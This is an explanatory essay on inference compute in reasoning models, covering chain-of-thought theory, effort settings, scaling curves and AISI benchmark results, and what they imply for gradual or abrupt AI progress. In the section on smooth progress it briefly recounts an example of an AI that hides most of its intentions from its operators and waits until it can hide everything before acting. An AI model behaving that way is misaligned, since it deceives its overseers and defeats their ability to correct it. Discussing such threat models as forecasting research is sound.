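# Deliberation as an adjustable amount of inference compute, and what this implies for gradual or sudden AI progress

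## What is the missing-piece argument, and why does deliberation matter to it?

Inference compute is the computation that a trained AI model uses to produce an answer. Training compute is the computation that its developers used to make it. Until about 2024, a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, typically used about as much computation on a hard question as on an easy one of the same length. Many models now let the user choose how much to use, and scores on tests of reasoning generally rise with inference compute. Deliberation, the slow working-through of a problem before answering it, now looks like something a user can adjust by degrees.

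The change matters to a dispute among people who study the future of AI, who have disagreed for nearly two decades about whether AI systems will improve gradually or in one abrupt leap. According to the missing-piece argument, AI lacks one ability that the others depend on, so adding it will cause an abrupt leap. Deliberation was an obvious candidate because language models had absorbed an enormous amount of knowledge but could not reliably reason through many steps. But if deliberation can vary in amount, it is harder to see how anyone could add it all at once.

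Language models read and write tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. They do a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token they write, so a model that writes more before answering computes more. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards successful attempts) to write long, useful chains of thought. Users can often choose an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, which changes how much the model thinks but not its weights, the numbers set during training. A token budget caps how much text the model may read and write on one task. Extra compute can go into one longer attempt (serial scaling) or many separate attempts (parallel scaling). The plateau is the budget beyond which extra compute no longer raises the score.

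Charts of inference compute nearly always use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the quantity by ten (1, 10, 100, 1,000). A straight line on such a chart means log-linear returns, where each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points to a score. Cost therefore rises much faster than the score. If a score of 50 costs a dollar a question and each tenfold increase adds ten points, a score of 60 costs ten dollars and a score of 80 costs a thousand.

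### The last gear

Written out as premises, the missing-piece argument runs like this:

1. Solving problems in general, as opposed to problems of one narrow kind, takes several distinct abilities, such as knowledge, memory and deliberation.
2. These abilities multiply each other's effects. They do not simply add up, so a system that has none of one ability gets little out of the rest. A bicycle without a chain does not go at nine tenths of its usual speed.
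3. AI systems have, or soon will have, all of these abilities but one.
4. Therefore, when someone supplies the last one, general problem-solving ability will jump.

The numbered form is a reconstruction, since the argument's proponents have mostly presented it as an analogy. The best-known version is in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has long warned of danger from advanced AI. He suggested that general intelligence might resemble "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

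The evidence came from human evolution. By Yudkowsky's figure, humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their DNA, and the gross anatomy of their brains is fairly similar, but only humans have a technological civilisation. Human tools also became much more sophisticated within the last few tens of thousands of years, which is very little time for evolution to change the brain much.

Yudkowsky called this only a light suggestion and gave three reasons for caution, which later retellings tend to drop. The two lineages separated long enough ago for much complex adaptation, so the human advantage could be the sum of many changes. The comparison also might not apply to systems that programmers build. And a gear cannot literally have been missing, because a machine does not work without one of its gears, and every ancestor of modern humans had a working brain. Yudkowsky's first candidate for the few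 last changes that may have produced the leap was reflection, "the brain modeling or controlling itself", and the second was a change in motivation, such as greater curiosity. Deliberation is closely related to reflection, since a person who works through a problem has to keep track of intermediate results, notice errors and decide what to try next.

*Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page on the debate, distinguishes two kinds of last piece. A "secret sauce" is a major conceptual breakthrough, while a "missing gear" may be a small addition with a disproportionate effect. The page describes Yudkowsky's writings as ambiguous between the two. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes a similar possibility from the book, that progress in AI algorithms could become very easy if researchers find a single last key insight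 when much else is ready.

The argument also concerns only "sudden emergence", one of two events that people call a "hard takeoff". According to the wiki page *Sudden emergence*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel coined the term for a leap from mostly inconsequential systems to extremely capable ones. The other event is an explosion of further progress after that leap, for example because AI systems start improving themselves. That requires a separate argument, so someone can reject the missing-piece argument and still expect an explosion.

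### What were chimpanzees selected for?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the most influential reply in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky responds to long passages of it in a transcript published later (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first and is usually almost as useful. Chimpanzees look like a clear exception, but in his account they are "nearly useless because they aren't optimized to be useful". Natural selection favoured chimpanzees that left more offspring, and an aptitude for science or engineering did little to help with that. Evolution makes gradual progress on the measure it selects for, but can change suddenly on any other measure. AI developers select for usefulness directly, and have strong reasons to adopt even a weak version of a valuable ability as soon as they can build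 it.

Yudkowsky thought this reply assumed its conclusion. A precursor may have 19 of the 20 insights behind a later system without having 95% of its ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added only a little innovation to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go performance. Yudkowsky also asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. On the apes, he argued that natural selection works by adding a modest number of genes. If a modest number turned something chimpanzee-like into something that can master nuclear physics, then some small changes in a mind's design must bring large gains in ability, whatever the selection pressures were.

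That seems right, but it shows only that such a leap is possible. It leaves open whether engineers who test for usefulness at every step would find the crucial ability last and all at once. Yudkowsky granted that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people optimise for generality, and that training neural networks on huge datasets had followed a path a bit more like Christiano's. AI Impacts, a group that studies technological history for clues about AI, raises another doubt in its review *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence). Humans may owe much of their success to language and the sharing of discoveries across a group. If so, we can learn little from comparing one human brain with one chimpanzee brain.

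The two men disagree most sharply about whether a system with a weak form of the missing ability would be proportionally useful. Nobody can settle this for apes, because nobody can strengthen one of a chimpanzee's mental faculties while holding the others constant. Researchers can do something close to this with a reasoning model by changing its effort setting.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts also tried to find out how surprising a leap would be if one knew nothing special about AI. It defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above its past trend, and it expresses the size in years of progress at the past rate. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) gives an example. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new development takes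 it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

The group applied this method to 38 historical trends, including bridge spans, explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Ten events produced jumps of more than a century that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one such jump, and on average these jumps supplied 14% of a trend's total progress. The researchers treat these rates as a loose upper bound because they sought out trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. One of them, discussing *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate attempt at a base rate, noted that a broad category such as robotics contains many technologies, most of which may never have jumped, so the rate for any single technology should be lower still. Two of the trends came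 from AI. The ratings of the best chess programs contained no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. The error rate in image recognition also showed no discontinuity of that size when the neural network AlexNet won the main competition in 2012, although the earlier trend consisted of only two years of data.

AI Impacts concluded that no argument it had seen justified expecting a large discontinuity in AI, and called the question open. Historical base rates are a reasonable place to start, but knowledge of a mechanism can override them. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how explosives improved over about a thousand years from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so there was no weak version of the bomb to build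 first with less. A physicist who understood this in 1940 should not have predicted the bomb's power from the history of gunpowder. The missing-piece argument amounts to a claim that intelligence also has a critical mass, and its defenders still have to say what that critical mass consists of.

### A toy model

A small piece of arithmetic shows which premise carries the weight. Let a system's output be its knowledge multiplied by its deliberation:

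output = knowledge × deliberation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that knowledge grows by 10 points a year. In the first case, deliberation is either off (0) or on (1), and someone discovers in year 8 how to turn it on. In the second, deliberation can take any value from 0 to 1, each increment of 0.2 requires ten times as much inference compute as the one before, and the compute people can afford grows tenfold every two years.

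| Year | Knowledge | Output if deliberation is a switch | Affordable inference compute | Deliberation if it is a matter of degree | Output if it is a matter of degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 0.4 | 16 |
| 6 | 60 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 36 |
| 8 | 80 | 80 | 10,000 | 0.8 | 64 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100,000 | 1.0 | 100 |

With the switch, seven years of growing knowledge produce no visible output, and then output rises by 80 points at once. With degrees, output is the square of the number of years, so it accelerates, but each year's gain is only two points larger than the last. Both versions use multiplication and end at 100, so premise 2 can be entirely true without producing a jump. The jump comes from a strict reading of premise 3, in which the last ability goes directly from completely absent to fully present.

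AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity is hard to apply to the switch. Output had been flat at zero, so any gain equals infinitely many years of past progress. AI Impacts sets such cases aside because every new product takes some count from zero to one. It argues that if a new trait mattered, some broader measure with a longer history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would jump too. But the switch need not start at exactly zero. If deliberation is at 0.1 before the discovery, output rises by one point a year to 7 and then jumps to 80. That is 73 years of progress in one year, a discontinuity of 72 years.

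Grace's account of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, fits the switch column. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, when the Wright brothers' machine already flew at about the average speed that the record-holding ocean liner reached in 1909. Their range had also improved gradually, but it worked as a switch for this purpose, because their speed didn't count towards an Atlantic crossing until they could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. Once they could, the record crossing became about four times faster in a single step.

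The model's slope, 0.2 for each tenfold increase, is also an assumption, and a better method could steepen it. In *Hard Takeoff* Yudkowsky associated logarithmic returns with crude algorithms. The chess computer Deep Blue searched the tree of possible moves and needed exponentially more computation for each gain in rating, whereas Garry Kasparov, the world champion, searched "the compressed regularities of chess". Yudkowsky took the growth of the human brain as a sign that reaching human intelligence does not involve logarithmic returns at all. On that view, log-linear curves for deliberation would suggest that today's models are still doing something like Deep Blue's search, and that replacing it could produce a leap. The table also assumes that people spend whatever they can afford. Anyone who bought 100,000 units of compute in year 6 would get an output of 60 instead of 36. Capability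 that is available but not bought is an inference overhang.

### Four things that can be smooth

"Smooth progress" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the next.

Progress is smooth in compute if a given model's score rises steadily as it uses more compute on each answer. Researchers can measure this in an afternoon by testing one model at several token budgets. The result describes that model but doesn't show how it gained the ability to use the extra compute.

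Whether progress is smooth in calendar time depends on when someone found the method, how fast prices fell, and how much customers would pay. AI Impacts' definition uses this sense of smoothness. A model's performance could rise in a straight line with compute and still appear as a sudden jump on a chart of the best available system by date.

A test score can rise gradually even while each problem on the test flips from nearly always failed to nearly always solved, because the score is an average over many problems. Someone who cares about one particular problem, such as a proof or a working cyberattack, will see a sudden change.

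Effects on the world are the furthest removed. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. That AI has reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that can hide everything has reason to act, so a small gain in skill produces a large change in behaviour. AI Impacts gives an economic reason to expect the reverse in most cases. If guns became a hundred times more useful at a muzzle speed of just over 500 metres a second, makers would invest heavily in reaching that speed early, and the first such gun would cost nearly a hundred times as much. Speed would jump, but value for money would hardly change. This reply works for thresholds that buyers can foresee, but is weaker where nobody knew the threshold existed.

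None of the four implies that progress is slow. The CeSIA textbook on AI safety treats continuity and speed as separate properties, since rapid progress can follow a predictable curve and slow progress can come in surprising steps. Christiano's "slow takeoff" requires only that world output double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3% Christiano took as normal. In the toy model, if affordable compute grew tenfold every month instead of every two years, deliberation would go from nothing to its maximum in five months, and every point would still lie on the same straight line.

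## How does a language model turn extra computation into better answers?

The toy model was built on the assumption that more inference compute means better deliberation. For language models, this holds because of how they produce each token. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its model of that name, describes a stack of 40 layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, using what the layer below computed for that token and the ones before it. The output of the top layer determines the next token. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass.

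A longer question gives each layer more tokens to process in parallel, but it doesn't add sequential steps. To get more of those, the model has to generate tokens. It feeds each new token back into the first layer, so the next pass can start from a result that took the previous pass all 40 layers to reach. A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens allows up to 40,000 layers of computation in sequence.

In one test, a model is given a list of n shuffles of five cups and must work out their final order. A person would apply the shuffles one at a time, but a transformer that answers at once has to combine all n in a single pass. It can save some layers by merging the shuffles in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, but a longer list still needs more layers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this task in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial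 Problems*. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five. Models that wrote out each intermediate order did well. To check whether the extra training information explained this, the researchers gave other models the same intermediate orders as training targets but didn't let them read the orders back, and those models failed too.

Extra tokens without useful content are not enough. A row of dots adds computation but carries no intermediate result from one pass to the next. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer whose chain of thought is replaced with filler or a restatement of the question cannot beat the task's ceiling, which is the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach on that task.

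### The power of a longer chain

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the set of problems a transformer can solve grows with the length of its chain of thought. The results depend on how fast the chain grows with the input length, n.

| Length of the chain | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems within reach of a fixed-depth circuit, which excludes the cups |
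| About log n tokens | Slightly more at most; it still cannot tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
| About n tokens | Any task that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, including the cups |
| About n² tokens | The one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

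The impossibility results in the first two rows depend on standard conjectures in complexity theory. The positive results rest on a transformer that Merrill and Sabharwal designed to imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token in the chain records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer finds the latest token that records a write there. A chain of t tokens can therefore reproduce t steps of the machine. A Turing machine can also reproduce a chain of t tokens in roughly t² + n² steps, so a short chain cannot solve a problem that needs vastly more steps than that.

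Turing machines are slow because they must move along the tape to reach a stored value. Sorting n items takes about n log n steps on an ordinary computer but can take n² log n on a Turing machine. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, removed most of this slowdown for three variants of the transformer. In their constructions, a chain of thought can run a textbook algorithm with an overhead per step that grows only as a power of log n.

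These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out. The upper limits do apply to trained models, within the proofs' mathematical idealisation. The theorems describe how the chain must lengthen as problems get larger. They do not predict log-linear returns, which concern how the score on a fixed set of problems changes with the inference budget.

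He and colleagues tested the theory on trained models. They used a version of the cups task that allows 60 of the 120 possible rearrangements, with up to 128 shuffles. Small transformers trained to write a chain solved every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Other models, trained to write chains of a fixed length, succeeded only when the chain had one step for every shuffle, so a chain half that long did not produce half as many correct answers. The researchers also erased the chains of openly available reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Nobody knows the ceiling for those problems, and models trained to reason in writing may have had little practice at answering immediately, so the drop does not measure how much sequential work the problems require.

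On tasks like the cups, a transformer that answers at once therefore lacks computation that extra knowledge cannot replace. This is much like what the missing-piece argument requires, but developers can add the computation one token at a time.

### One chain, many attempts or a search

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents everything a model could write in response to a question as a tree. The question is the root, each branch adds a token, and each leaf is a finished answer. Serial scaling uses all the compute on one path. It needs little extra software, but if the model misreads the question early on, it can recover only by noticing and revising the mistake within the same text.

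In parallel scaling, a model generates many candidate answers, and the simplest way to choose among them is to take the most common one. If a model reaches the right answer in 30% of its attempts and scatters the other 70% over dozens of different wrong answers, a single attempt usually fails, but the right answer will almost always get the most votes among 100 attempts. If one wrong answer turns up 40% of the time, however, voting becomes more likely to select it as the number of attempts grows.

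With a reliable checker, only one attempt needs to succeed. For code, the checker may be a set of tests, and for a formal proof it is a program that verifies each step. The useful measure is then coverage, the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds. Most questions have no such checker, so developers often train a second model to score the answers and keep the one with the highest score. Hariri and colleagues warn that accuracy can then fall as the number of attempts rises, because it becomes more likely that a wrong answer will get a high score. Incomplete tests have a similar weakness, since more attempts produce more wrong programs that happen to pass.

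In search, the system chooses among partial answers. The model writes several possible opening steps, a scorer rates them, and the controlling software drops the weak ones and has the model extend the rest. This saves the compute needed to finish unpromising attempts, but it risks dropping a correct approach that looks poor at first. Many systems combine the methods, for example by using search to produce several complete solutions and then voting among them.

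Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, expected serial scaling to work better because later steps can build on earlier ones. The theory gives this some support, since a vote among a fixed number of answers produced without a chain of thought is still a computation of fixed depth and cannot exceed the same limit on the cups task. Separate attempts are more useful when the hard part is finding the right idea, because each attempt may start from a different one.

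### Runs that outgrow the context

An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the commands it writes. The model writes reasoning and a command, the software runs the command and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. In its coding tests, DeepSeek allowed up to 500 of these rounds per task. Token count is a less reliable measure of computation for an agent, because a ten-token command can start a program that performs billions of operations.

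All this text has to fit in the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, which is one million tokens for DeepSeek's model. When the window fills up, the software can have the model summarize what it has done, what it found and what remains, then start a fresh window with the summary in place of the old text. Programmers call this compaction. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that DeepSeek ran one of its cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, because it has this feature. Compaction lets a run continue indefinitely, but the model loses any detail the summary omits unless it has saved that detail in a file.

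Long reasoning can cause problems well before it fills a model's context window. *InftyThink+* (2026) tested a small reasoning model with limits of up to 64,000 tokens. Even at the higher limits, the model left some competition mathematics problems unfinished, which the paper attributes to repetitive, unproductive deliberation. The model also generated fewer tokens per second as its output grew longer. The paper gives the unfinished problems and the slowdown as reasons for seeking an alternative to a single ever-longer chain of reasoning.

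Several agents can also share a task. DeepSeek trained a lead agent to create teammates, assign them tasks and exchange messages with them. The training reward included a bonus for delegating and a penalty on the longest chain of steps that had to be done in order, which favoured work the team could do in parallel. Teams outscored single agents at every deadline in two programming tests, but a team can use more compute than a single agent in the same time because several agents can write at once.

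### How developers make an effort setting

A model first has to learn to use a long chain of reasoning. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, traces the published training method to DeepSeek-R1, which came about four months after OpenAI's o1 popularised reasoning models. The developers collect mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Each attempt by the model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, plus a reward for following the required format. Training then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek also tried rewarding the content of the reasoning, but found that this did not help. Rewards for the answer and its format were enough for the model to learn to write intermediate explanations and to go back and correct itself.

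This recipe gives the user no control over how long the model reasons. Early in 2025 Muennighoff and colleagues tried a very simple way to add that control, which they called budget forcing. They trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters (weights) for 26 minutes on 16 chips to imitate 1,000 worked solutions. To make the model stop reasoning, their software inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the words "Final Answer:". To make it continue, the software blocked that marker and inserted the word "Wait". In one example the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after the inserted "Wait" it went through the word again and found three.

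Forced continuation raised the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 50% to 57%, a gain of two correct answers out of 30. The score leveled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The method made it easy to lengthen deliberation from outside, but the model had not learned how to use the extra computation.

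Developers now build control over reasoning length into training, usually by penalizing tokens, and the results depend on how the penalty is designed. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment with a model that writes queries for a recommendation system. When the researchers rewarded quality alone, the quality score rose from 65.5% to 73.2%, and the median reasoning chain grew from 52 tokens to 62. They then penalized length regardless of whether the result was good. At first the model scored 72.8% with a median of six tokens, but with further training it almost stopped reasoning, and quality fell to 64.8%, below the initial 65.5%. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) proposes a more selective penalty that applies only to tokens after the first correct answer. A short survey in *APR* (2026) describes other methods, which estimate a problem's difficulty and adjust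 the pressure to be brief accordingly.

Developers get several levels of effort from one set of weights by labeling the level during training. *SABER* (2025) sorts training problems into tiers by how many tokens the original model used on them, then trains the model to keep to the tier named in its instructions. *E1* uses relative effort instead of a fixed number of tokens, because to specify a number, a user would need to know in advance how hard the problem is. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on an earlier DeepSeek model, describes three modes that the developers trained with different length penalties and context windows.

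For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek replaced the modes with a scale from 1 to 100. During training, an instruction states the effort level b, and each attempt loses part of its reward according to its length:

penalty = k(b) × tokens ÷ reference length, up to a fixed maximum

k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − b₀)/τ)

Here b₀ is the lowest effort level used in training, k₀ is the penalty at that level, and τ determines how quickly the penalty falls as effort rises. With invented values of 10,000 tokens for the reference length, k₀ = 0.4, b₀ = 25 and τ = 25, another 10,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.40 at effort 25, 0.15 at 50, 0.05 at 75 and 0.02 at 100. If a correct answer has a reward of 1, those tokens are worth writing at effort 25 only if they raise the chance of success by more than 40 percentage points, compared with about two points at effort 100. The training compares each attempt only with other attempts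 at the same problem and effort level, so a short low-effort answer is never compared with a long high-effort one.

DeepSeek chose the exponential on the assumption that the benefit of one more token also shrinks exponentially as the chain grows. The best length is where that benefit equals the penalty for the token, so each equal increase in effort adds the same number of tokens. If returns were log-linear instead, the benefit of one more token would be inversely proportional to the length of the chain, and each equal increase in effort would multiply the number of tokens by the same factor and add the same number of points to the score. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* calls its own derivation an approximation and notes that actual lengths may deviate from it.

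DeepSeek offers three points on this scale, named low (50), high (75) and max (100). The model also responds to intermediate values that were not used in training. But going from 25 to 100 makes the output only about 2.5 times as long, which is less than half of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale. To increase compute by several factors of ten, users have to add many attempts or long agent runs. Some products already combine these methods in one menu. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes with five or six settings each, and Raschka expects the Ultra setting to use about as much effort as Max but finish sooner by dividing the work among four agents.

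An effort setting guides how much a language model reasons but, unlike a token budget, does not impose a hard limit. Thinking Machines' model Inkling accepts any effort value from 0 up to but not including 1. According to the company's documentation page *Thinking effort*, a higher value guarantees neither a longer response nor a more accurate one. The model may still reason even when effort is set to zero. The token limit is set separately, so an answer may be cut off if a user raises the effort without raising the limit.

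### What the extra tokens cost

During a forward pass, each weight in use takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. That gives a simple estimate:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek's model has 552 billion parameters in its main network but uses 16 billion for each token it generates and 8 billion for each token it processes as input. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a chain of 10,000 tokens requires 2 × 100 billion × 10,000 = 2 × 10^15 operations. Ten million tokens require 2 × 10^18, a thousand times as many. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second without interruption would need two seconds for the 10,000 tokens and 33 minutes for the ten million.

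A smaller model can generate more tokens with the same amount of compute. At maximum effort, DeepSeek's model generates an average of 86,100 tokens per problem on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition questions. The model has 16 billion active parameters, so an average problem takes about 2.8 × 10^15 operations, as many as the 100-billion-parameter model would use to generate 14,000 tokens.

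The estimate leaves out attention, the part of each layer that draws on earlier tokens. A standard transformer compares every new token with all the previous ones, so a chain 1,000 times longer requires about a million times as many comparisons. For very long texts, these comparisons can become the largest part of the computation. Newer designs avoid most of them by comparing each new token with only a selection of the earlier text. In DeepSeek's model, the computation for each new token rises by only a quarter when the context grows from about 4,000 tokens to a million.

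The formula also gives the same amount of compute for serial and parallel scaling, although the waiting times differ. Ten million tokens could be one agent run that passes through at least ten context windows of a million tokens each, or 1,000 separate attempts of 10,000 tokens each. At 100 tokens a second, the single run takes about 28 hours, while the 1,000 attempts finish in 100 seconds if there are enough chips to run them all at once.

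## What do the measured scaling curves show?

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published on 12 September with the announcement of o1, contains two scatter plots that drew wide attention to inference compute. Both show the model's accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with one attempt per question. The first plots accuracy against the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, and the second against the compute the model used to answer. In both, accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

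OpenAI left the numbers off both horizontal axes. Readers could see that more thinking helped, but not whether the last dot used ten times as much compute as the first or a million times as much. They also could not measure the curve themselves, because OpenAI had fixed the amount of thinking in the models it released. ARC Prize, which runs a competition based on visual puzzles, pointed this out a day later in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and argued that a model has no single objective score when the score depends on how much compute the model may use.

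Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, later supplied the scale in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using a version of the chart that OpenAI had labelled. Each compute axis covers a factor of about 100. Over that range of inference compute, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80%, or about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Ord found about the same slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on other AIME problems and for several OpenAI models on ARC Prize's puzzles, though for some combinations of model and test, accuracy levels off below 80% or rises more slowly. Accuracy rises about half as steeply with training compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns against drawing strong conclusions from that comparison because it rests on few data points.

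### A straight line with a multiplying cost

On a line that rises 30 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, each further point takes about 8% more compute than the model was already using. Going from 79% to 80% therefore takes over 90 times as much additional compute as going from 20% to 21%.

Ord had criticised charts of this kind in January 2025 in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, an essay for the research group Forethought. People are used to charts with a logarithmic vertical axis, such as those of the number of transistors on a chip, where a straight line means exponential growth. The o1 chart has a logarithmic horizontal axis, so its straight line means that compute must grow exponentially to produce steady gains, which Ord called "the characteristic signature of brute force". Running a model many times and keeping the best answer produces the same shape, so the line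 alone could not show that o1 was doing anything cleverer. Ord guessed that it was, but thought OpenAI's data gave little evidence of this.

Ord is right about the cost, but his argument that it indicates brute force is weaker. Benchmarks mix short and long tasks, and long tasks take more tokens for the same reason that they take a person more hours. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from spending more on a model relative to what a human would cost on the same task. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. A model that uses ten times the tokens on a task ten times as long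 is not searching blindly, even if the benchmark chart shows a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

Ord also described what real improvement would look like. If a curve only moves to the left, each score takes less compute by some constant factor. On the o1 line, a model that needed a third of the compute would score 14 points higher at any given amount of compute, which is useful, but the compute needed would still grow exponentially with the score. A steeper slope is better. If the o1 line became twice as steep, the climb from 20% to 80% would take ten times the compute instead of a hundred. Ord's example comes from game-playing programs, which look ahead through a tree of moves. With b options per move, looking d moves ahead means examining b^d positions. Alpha-beta pruning, a method for skipping branches that cannot affect the choice, can cut this to about b^(d/2), so a program can look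 twice as far ahead with the same compute. A higher plateau would also be a real improvement, because it would allow scores that the older system could not reach with any amount of compute.

Checking any of this requires testing old and new models over the same range of compute budgets. OpenAI's charts comparing o1 with its successor, o3, on ARC Prize's puzzles did not show both models over the same range.

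### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

The most thorough test of this kind is AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It compared three generations of Anthropic models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) with three generations of OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026, and tested all six on five benchmarks. It also includes earlier AISI data on two cybersecurity benchmarks, with ten models on one and five on the other, including Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026.

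| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Most tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Complete jobs at a computer's command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Solve problems in real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solve expert-level mathematics problems | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Answer expert questions from many academic fields | 100 | 5 million |
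| HealthBench Hard | Answer medical questions, marked against physicians' criteria | 100 | 10 million |
| Cyber CTFs | Find a hidden "flag" by exploiting a security flaw | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Attack a simulated company network in 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

On the five main benchmarks, each model had five runs at every task in each of two conditions and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In the first condition, the software confirmed only that it had saved each answer. In the second, it reported whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned) and ended the run at the first fully correct one. All the cybersecurity runs had the second kind of feedback. The software compacted the running text when it passed 130,000 tokens. On the main benchmarks, a second model stopped the run if three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same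 answer.

The curves can never fall, because a run counts as successful from the moment it first submits a correct answer, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission of the runs without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse. The curves also track progress within runs that all had the large budget. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, distinguishes this from starting a new run for each budget, since someone who expects to work for a week may begin differently from someone who has a day.

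### What the extra tokens bought

McFadyen and colleagues compared each benchmark score at the full budget with the score at the largest budget other evaluators typically use. The last column below gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Full budget | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
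| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The study describes both software benchmarks as having little left to gain beyond typical budgets. For TerminalBench, this is mostly because the budget rose by only 37%. Its gain per tenfold increase in budget is close to FrontierMath's. AISI's own summary reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between one million and ten million tokens. This is consistent with the study's description because the summary measures the same curves from a different starting point.

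The gains vary widely between models. On FrontierMath and HLE, the reported spread is nearly as large as the average gain. The FrontierMath results are also based on only 12 problems, each worth more than eight percentage points, and some of them may have been in the newer models' training data.

There is no comparable average for the cybersecurity tasks, but about 8% of the Cyber CTFs were solved only in runs of ten million tokens or more. The Last Ones would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated longer time horizons for the same models when they had larger budgets.

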